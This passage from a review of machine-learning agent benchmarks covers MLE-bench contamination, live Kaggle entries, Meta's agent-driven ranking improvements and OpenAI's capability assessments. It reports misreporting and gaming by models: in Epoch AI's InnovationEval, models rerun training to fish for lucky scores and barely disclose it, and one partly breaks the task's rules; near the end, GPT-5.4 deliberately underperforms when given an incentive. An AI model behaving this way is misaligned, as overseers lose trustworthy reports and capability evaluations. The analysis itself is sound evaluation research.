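Li and colleagues use a date limit instead. Their MLE-Live framework gives agents 12,951 discussions and 15,733 notebooks from the 75 MLE-bench competitions, all published before the competition's deadline. Agents therefore get only information that the human entrants could have had, though they can read from the start material that some entrants saw only at the end. Their agent CoMind, using this material and OpenAI's o4-mini, won medals on 36.0% of the tasks.

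Access to public code does not automatically help an agent. In a test on 20 Lite competitions with five hours per task, Li and colleagues found that AIDE beat 51.2% of human entrants on average. The figure fell to 46.9% when they added the most popular public notebooks to its prompts, and was 51.0% when AIDE could search both notebooks and discussions. CoMind, which analyses and combines the public material, reached 66.8% with the same language model.

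Jin and colleagues measured how much advice drawn from solutions to other tasks can help an agent. They sorted 160 Kaggle competitions into 12 groups and held out one from each group for testing. A language model then wrote advice based on the winning solutions to the other 148. None of those 148 could have been influenced by the held-out competition in its group, so none was a later round of it. The tested agent had no web search.

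With the advice, the agent's average score rose from 0.302 to 0.676. The scale runs from the worst to the best run in the main comparison on each task, so the predictions were not necessarily twice as good. The same language model produced both results, so its own memory of the competitions is unlikely to explain the gain.

For example, the advice reduced the average error from 228 to 65 on the task of forecasting the electricity use and production of Estonian households and businesses with solar panels. In one run without advice, the agent used readings from two hours before each forecast, although in the test the readings arrived two days late. Its validation error was 29 and its test error was 234. The advice included a general rule to use only information that will be available when the forecast is made. In a run where the agent followed this rule, the validation error was slightly higher,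 at 32, but the test error was 57. The rule came from competitions about COVID-19 cases, small businesses and retail sales, so it was ordinary engineering knowledge rather than a solution to this task.

### Old competitions and new ones

If memory raises scores, agents should do worse on competitions that are too recent to be in their training data. Chan and colleagues found that their agents won medals on competitions from 2013 to 2022 but struggled with later ones. But they note that the later competitions are often harder, which could produce the same pattern.

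In *KompeteAI*, Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 11 competitions from 2024 and 2025 and on 15 older ones from the Lite split. They submitted the prediction files to Kaggle, which still accepts late entries and scores them on the original test data. No agent won a medal on the recent competitions. The best agent beat 14% of human entrants on the recent competitions and 47.6% on the older ones.

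Memorisation could explain part of this drop, but the recent competitions also had large prizes and strong human entrants, who had nearly the same tools as the agents. Kulibaba and colleagues mainly blame the agents' limited methods, because top human teams used outside datasets and generated extra training data. The agents had six hours per task and used Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek R1. Those models are far behind the best ones of late 2026, so the agents' lack of medals does not show how a current agent would do.

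Another of their experiments compared MLE-bench's test sets with Kaggle's own for older competitions. Six combinations of agent and language model attempted each competition once. The medal rates correspond to 18 medals on MLE-bench's test sets and nine on Kaggle's, with only three medals common to both.

Memorised rows could produce a gap like this, because Kaggle's own test answers are usually private. Kulibaba and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the new test sets are not equivalent to the originals. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few medals. Whichever explanation is right, submitting to Kaggle protects against memorised answers, but agents can still use memorised strategies from past winners.

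*AutoMind* (2025) adds two tasks from recent competitions to 15 from MLE-bench, because most MLE-bench tasks date from before 2023. *AgentGA* (2026) keeps the old competitions but advises readers to interpret its scores as performance given the model's prior knowledge, not as the ability to solve each task from scratch. New tasks invented by language models have no published winning solutions, but the model being tested may already know the datasets they use.

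### Competitions still in progress

An agent that enters an unfinished competition cannot have memorised the winning solution. Li and colleagues entered CoMind in eight such competitions and submitted its prediction files directly to Kaggle. On average, CoMind ranked ahead of 92.6% of human competitors.

| Competition | CoMind's rank | Teams | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground Series S5E9 | 4 | 1,966 | top 0.2% |
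| Impostor Hunt | 26 | 1,037 | top 2.5% |
| RSNA Aneurysm | 35 | 788 | top 4.4% |
| MABe Behavior | 3 | 51 | top 5.9% |
| China Real Estate | 43 | 437 | top 9.8% |
| ARIEL 2025 | 90 | 827 | top 10.9% |
| Diamond Price | 8 | 67 | top 11.9% |
| DIG4BIO Raman | 22 | 167 | top 13.2% |

CoMind's positions in all eight live competitions would earn at least a bronze medal under MLE-bench's rules, although it won medals on only 36.0% of the MLE-bench tasks. The live results are therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that these agents succeed only on competitions they have memorised. But the two medal rates are not directly comparable, because other teams could still overtake CoMind before the deadline and eight competitions are a small sample.

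CoMind also read the other entrants' public notebooks, which the experiment's rules allowed. It improved on the best public notebook in five of the eight competitions. In the other three, resubmitting that notebook would have done at least as well. An agent's rank in a live competition therefore needs to be compared with the best public solution as well as the average entrant.

Organisers can also create a new competition for the purpose. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes one that ran for ten days in October 2025, in which 29 teams totalling 80 people made successful submissions. The teams could use any AI tools. Afterwards, the organisers ran AI systems without human help, scored them in the same way and calculated where each would have ranked among the teams. This compares agents with people who have access to similar technology, which the old Kaggle leaderboards cannot do. But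 29 teams are a small field, and later models may train on whatever the organisers and entrants publish, which would make the tasks a less reliable test of how agents handle new problems.

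## What a high score says about real machine-learning work

An agent that wins medals without using leaked labels, test scores or borrowed solutions has shown that it can build good models for old Kaggle competitions. But companies and safety researchers usually want to know something broader, such as whether the agent could do an engineer's job or speed up AI research. Whether medals are good evidence of these broader abilities is a question of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability people use it to judge.

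### What a competition provides

For MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues selected competitions with clear problem statements and metrics, and clean, well-documented data. They acknowledge that AI research may begin without a clear problem, and that working out which data and metric to use is part of the job. An MLE-bench agent also gets feedback quickly, because it can calculate a validation score as soon as a model finishes training.

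A hospital that wants fewer missed appointments would have to do much more than produce accurate predictions. Its staff might first ask for a model that predicts who will miss an appointment, but even a very accurate one could be useless if those patients ignore reminders. It might be better to predict whose behaviour a phone call would change, but the hospital will have no data on that until it has called some patients and not others. Someone also has to decide how many wasted calls one kept appointment is worth, connect the model to the booking system, and notice if its predictions get worse when the clinic changes its hours. On Kaggle, the host makes most of these decisions before the competition opens.

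Chan and colleagues argue that the remaining work covers many core skills of AI research, including preparing large datasets, managing long training runs and debugging models that perform badly. But these skills are only part of the job. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has divided the research work of a leading AI company into more than 60 tasks in six categories.

### A live test at Meta

*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes how Meta used agents of this kind on a working product, to improve the model that ranks the suggestions people see when they tap a search bar, before they type anything. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, proposes a change, edits the code, trains the new model and keeps the change if the score improves enough. AIDE follows much the same loop on a Kaggle task.

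The first version of the agent optimised a measure of how well the model predicted clicks. Its scores rose, but the gains did not reliably carry over to live results. The metric gave too much credit for easy cases, in which people were heading straight for a particular page. The engineers diagnosed this and wrote a new metric:

L = 0.3 × click error + 0.7 × downstream error.

The downstream error measures how well the model predicts what people do after they click. Both errors are normalised entropies, which compare the model's log loss with that of a model that always predicts the average rate, so lower is better. The engineers gave the downstream error more weight because it had tracked live results better in earlier experiments. An MLE-bench agent never has to question its metric in this way, because it only needs a good score on the metric it is given.

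With the new metric, the agent completed 1,097 experiments in 31 days and kept 325 of the changes. Several of these were techniques from published research that the team had never tried. The combined error fell about 3.4%, from 0.661 to 0.639. Meta then ran a live test for more than a week, showing some users the old model's suggestions and others the new model's. The new model raised search volume by 0.23%, with a 95% interval from 0.08% to 0.38%. This is good evidence that an agent can improve a large commercial system by optimizing a metric.

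The 325 accepted changes are weaker evidence than the live test. The agent kept a change if it beat a control run from the same round by at least 0.0005, the average difference the team had seen between such control runs. If those differences follow a normal distribution, a change with no effect would pass about 21% of the time. The actual acceptance rate was 29.6%, so luck could account for many of the acceptances. Li and colleagues advise readers to treat the acceptances as decisions made during a search. But the total improvement is about 45 times the threshold, so it is very unlikely to be noise.

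People still did much of the work. They supplied ideas when progress stalled, redirected the agent after it failed eight times in a row to improve the training algorithm, reviewed the final model and ran the live test. The new model made suggestions appear more slowly. The agent's metric did not include speed, so the engineers had to notice the delay and decide whether the gain was worth it. The live metric also needs interpretation, since people may search more because they like the suggestions or because they did not find what they wanted the first time. Li and colleagues say that other engagement measures moved in the right direction but give no figures for them.

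Feedback was also slower and took more compute than on MLE-bench. A typical experiment took three and a half hours on 64 GPUs, and the whole campaign used about 360,000 GPU hours. That equals 200 full passes through MLE-bench at its maximum of 1,800 GPU hours each, though on different hardware. The campaign produced only one live comparison, which is not enough to show how large an offline gain has to be before users notice it.

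### Changing a system that people already use

At a company, a trained model is part of a larger program that loads data, answers requests and raises an alarm when something goes wrong. *MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can change such programs safely. MLOps is short for machine-learning operations, the work of keeping these systems running. The benchmark has 212 tasks based on 31 public code repositories, and its results come from 187 of them. An agent might have to reject malformed data, record which settings produced a model, or block the release of a model that fails a check.

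Some of each task's automatic tests check the new behaviour, and others check that existing features still work. An agent completes a task only if every test passes.

| System | Tasks completed | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 31.2% | 68.7% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 19.4% | 52.9% |
| Basic agent with GPT-5.5 | 16.9% | 47.9% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5% | 52.3% |
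| Basic agent with Sonnet 4.6 | 14.5% | 39.2% |
| Basic agent with GPT-5.2 | 13.4% | 31.4% |

Tran and colleagues are probably too generous to the agents when they interpret the gap between the two columns as a sign that agents often make substantial partial progress. Of the 1,299 tests, 736 check existing features, and an agent that changed nothing should pass nearly all of those, or about 57% of the total. Five of the six systems passed a smaller share than that, so their changes must often have broken something that worked. Failed imports, which can stop a program from starting, account for 20% to 36% of the failed tasks, depending on the system.

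Many other failures came from code that ran but did the wrong thing. For example, the tests check for inputs that are calculated differently when the model is in use than during training. If a model trained on delivery distances in kilometres receives miles from the live system, it still returns a prediction for every order, but the predictions are bad. An MLE-bench agent can make a similar mistake between its training and test data, but it only has to get the conversion right once, in code that nobody will use again. Preparing a model's inputs is a central Kaggle skill, yet it was one of the harder categories on MLOps-Bench for several agents.

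These percentages can't be compared directly with medal rates, which depend on how people did. Tran and colleagues report no results for human engineers, so nobody knows whether 31.2% is far below what a person would achieve. A language model helped write the tasks, and they may be tidier than real requests. The systems tested are several versions behind the best ones of late 2026, so the scores are better evidence that this work requires additional skills than of how well current agents do it.

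### Finding a new method

Kaggle competitors can win by choosing and combining known methods well, but research also requires new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports first results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can invent a method as useful as one that people recently published. The published method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a language model on its own earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU hours, no internet access and a strong existing method to improve on.

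Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of time and excluded the part of Sol's gain that came from breaking the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. They conclude that AI is still far from automating AI research, but expect models to keep improving quickly.

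The agents in this test had a fixed goal and a score to improve, as on MLE-bench, so an unclear problem cannot explain their poor results. Lack of ideas is only part of the explanation. The later models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the full text in a separate experiment, but none of the three matched the published result.

Both of the original models also repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol did not mention them. On MLE-bench, an agent gains little by picking a lucky validation score, because the hidden test set determines the result. A research team does not have a hidden test set for every claim, so someone has to check the agent's work. A medal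 rate therefore does not show whether an agent reports its results honestly.

One project is a small sample, and the comparison holds the agents to a high standard because SDPO is a published success, which many human research projects never produce. A fairer comparison would give several researchers the same problem and computing budget and count how many match SDPO.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested agents without a fixed metric. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and each paper's own authors graded the results. According to R&D World, the agents' automatic reviews found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents largely failed to fix them and kept following unpromising directions. When the automatic reviews disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

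Agents do much better when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well language models design experiments for eight fixed research problems. The model decides what to try and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, does the programming. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient in its use of computing time as the best human expert on each problem. If an expert needed 23 GPU hours to reach a certain score, the model would need about ten. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it is fairly clear that the model is ahead, but uncertain by how much.

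Sherburn, who also co-wrote *MLE-bench*, recruited 24 experts for this comparison, so each problem had only a few human attempts. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that agents can only try settings at random until one works.

### A core skill or tuning to a known metric

Someone who trusts MLE-bench scores can cite the Meta and TasteVal cases, where agents improved a model by choosing experiments, running code and learning from the results, as a Kaggle task also requires. On this view, the benchmark leaves out parts of the job but measures an important part that takes engineers a lot of time.

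A sceptic would reply that high scores mostly reward tuning to a known metric. Meta's results partly support this. Li and colleagues list the ten changes that contributed most to the final model. Six changed the model's structure. The other four only adjusted training settings, such as how heavily each kind of error counts, and they account for about half of the listed gain. Two of those four gave more weight to downstream predictions during training, an obvious thing to try when those predictions make up 70% of the metric.

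However, adjusting settings alone does not seem to be enough to do well. On AutoResearchExam, Bespoke Labs' set of 24-hour research tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 narrowly led the leaderboard and changed only settings in a smaller share of its rounds than any other model. Bespoke Labs caution that this does not prove that less tuning causes better results.

The sceptic has a stronger case for a broader claim, that a prediction-file benchmark measures only how well an agent does on a metric someone else has chosen, whatever methods the agent uses. That choice matters a great deal. An agent that was very good at improving Meta's first metric, for example, would have produced a long series of gains that users never noticed. A high MLE-bench score is therefore most informative about work in which people have already found a metric they can trust and check the result before using it.

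### Scores in company safety assessments

Chan and colleagues suggested that three companies could use MLE-bench in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's use of it is the best documented. OpenAI usually publishes a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, when it releases the model. Its December 2024 card for o1 used MLE-bench to measure progress towards self-improvement. In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini under a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which made AI self-improvement one of three risk categories the company tracks.

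A model reaches the High level in this category if it is equivalent to "a performant mid-career research engineer". In December 2025, OpenAI concluded from four tests that GPT-5.2 had not reached this level. One was MLE-bench, using 30 of its 75 competitions. The other three tested whether the model could reproduce code changes by OpenAI staff, replicate published papers, and explain problems that had delayed OpenAI's researchers by at least a day. The last test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, contains 20 such problems.

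OpenAI used MLE-bench again to assess GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, and both models stayed below High. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI added a test with 41 real bugs from its research experiments, and the model's median score was 50.5%.

| Model | Result on MLE-bench | Best result on OpenAI-Proof Q&A among the models compared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | similar to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 8% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) |
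| GPT-5.4 Thinking | significantly better than the models compared | 8.33% (GPT-5.2-Codex) |
| GPT-5.5 | better than GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5.8% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |

It is less clear whether OpenAI still relies on MLE-bench for its newest models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, by September 2026, OpenAI had a system that could complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Records of that work should be better evidence about AI research ability than another set of Kaggle results.

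Prediction files are also used to assess a different kind of risk. In July 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on a task about a virus that scientists use to deliver gene therapy. The model receives 5,000 labelled variants of the virus's shell and predicts how well 1,000 others will assemble. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, while a simple baseline scored 0.288. OpenAI provisionally treats a score of 0.600 as a warning sign. The format suits this purpose better than it suits assessing research ability, because the task directly tests the skill OpenAI is worried about, which is predicting which variants will work.

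### Whether the scores predict other results

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether MLE-bench scores predict results on other research benchmarks. A simple correlation would not be enough to show this, because newer language models do better on almost everything. Across models from 2024 to 2026, medal rates would probably also correlate with scores on a chemistry exam. A better test would compare models of similar general ability and check whether those with more medals also complete more MLOps-Bench tasks.

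OpenAI's system cards offer a little evidence that winning more medals on MLE-bench does not bring a matching improvement in diagnosing the hardest problems inside a company. MLE-bench results improved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, but neither GPT-5.4 Thinking nor GPT-5.5 set a new best on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which tests that kind of diagnosis. But OpenAI-Proof Q&A has only 20 problems, so a score of 5.8% or 8.33% amounts to one or two correct answers, and a model could improve a good deal before its score changed.

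Results seem to carry over from one benchmark to another when the format stays the same. For example, the agent that Hambardzumyan and colleagues developed on MLE-bench also did well on AIRS-Bench, and both benchmarks grade a prediction file against a fixed metric.

Benchmark scores may also become a worse guide to ability at other work over time. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark. Training on Kaggle tasks nearly doubled the medal rate of the small Qwen model described earlier, but nobody has measured whether the training also made the model better at maintaining software or choosing a research question. If it did not, the model's medal rate became a worse guide to those abilities.

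### What a low or a high score could justify

A low score can help a company argue that a model is not yet dangerous in this respect. A model that cannot solve a well-defined problem with clean data probably cannot do the work of a research engineer, who also has to handle badly defined ones. But the argument works only if the test brought out what the model can do, which requires a suitable scaffold and enough time and computing power. GPT-4o's medal rate was ten times as high in one scaffold as in another, so a company that used only the weaker scaffold would have badly underestimated the model.

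A model might also do badly on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked GPT-5.4 for this. According to OpenAI's system card, the model's accuracy on one set of questions fell by six percentage points when it had an incentive to underperform. Apollo Research found no such behaviour unless the model had an explicit goal that gave it a reason to underperform. A low score is more convincing when the company also reports a check like this.

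A high MLE-bench score is weak evidence that a model has reached the High level, because the job that defines that level includes much that the benchmark leaves out. But it does remove one reason to think the model falls short. OpenAI reasons the same way about hacking. Its system card for GPT-5.4 calls strong results on three cybersecurity tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. Because the model met the requirements of all three, OpenAI could not rule out High capability and treated the model as High.

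The text of the cards for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gives no comparable threshold for MLE-bench, so readers can't tell what medal rate, if any, would have changed OpenAI's conclusion. A threshold set in advance would make the score more useful. Once a model passed it, OpenAI could no longer cite MLE-bench as a reason for ruling out High capability and would have to rely on tests closer to research, such as debugging its own failed experiments.
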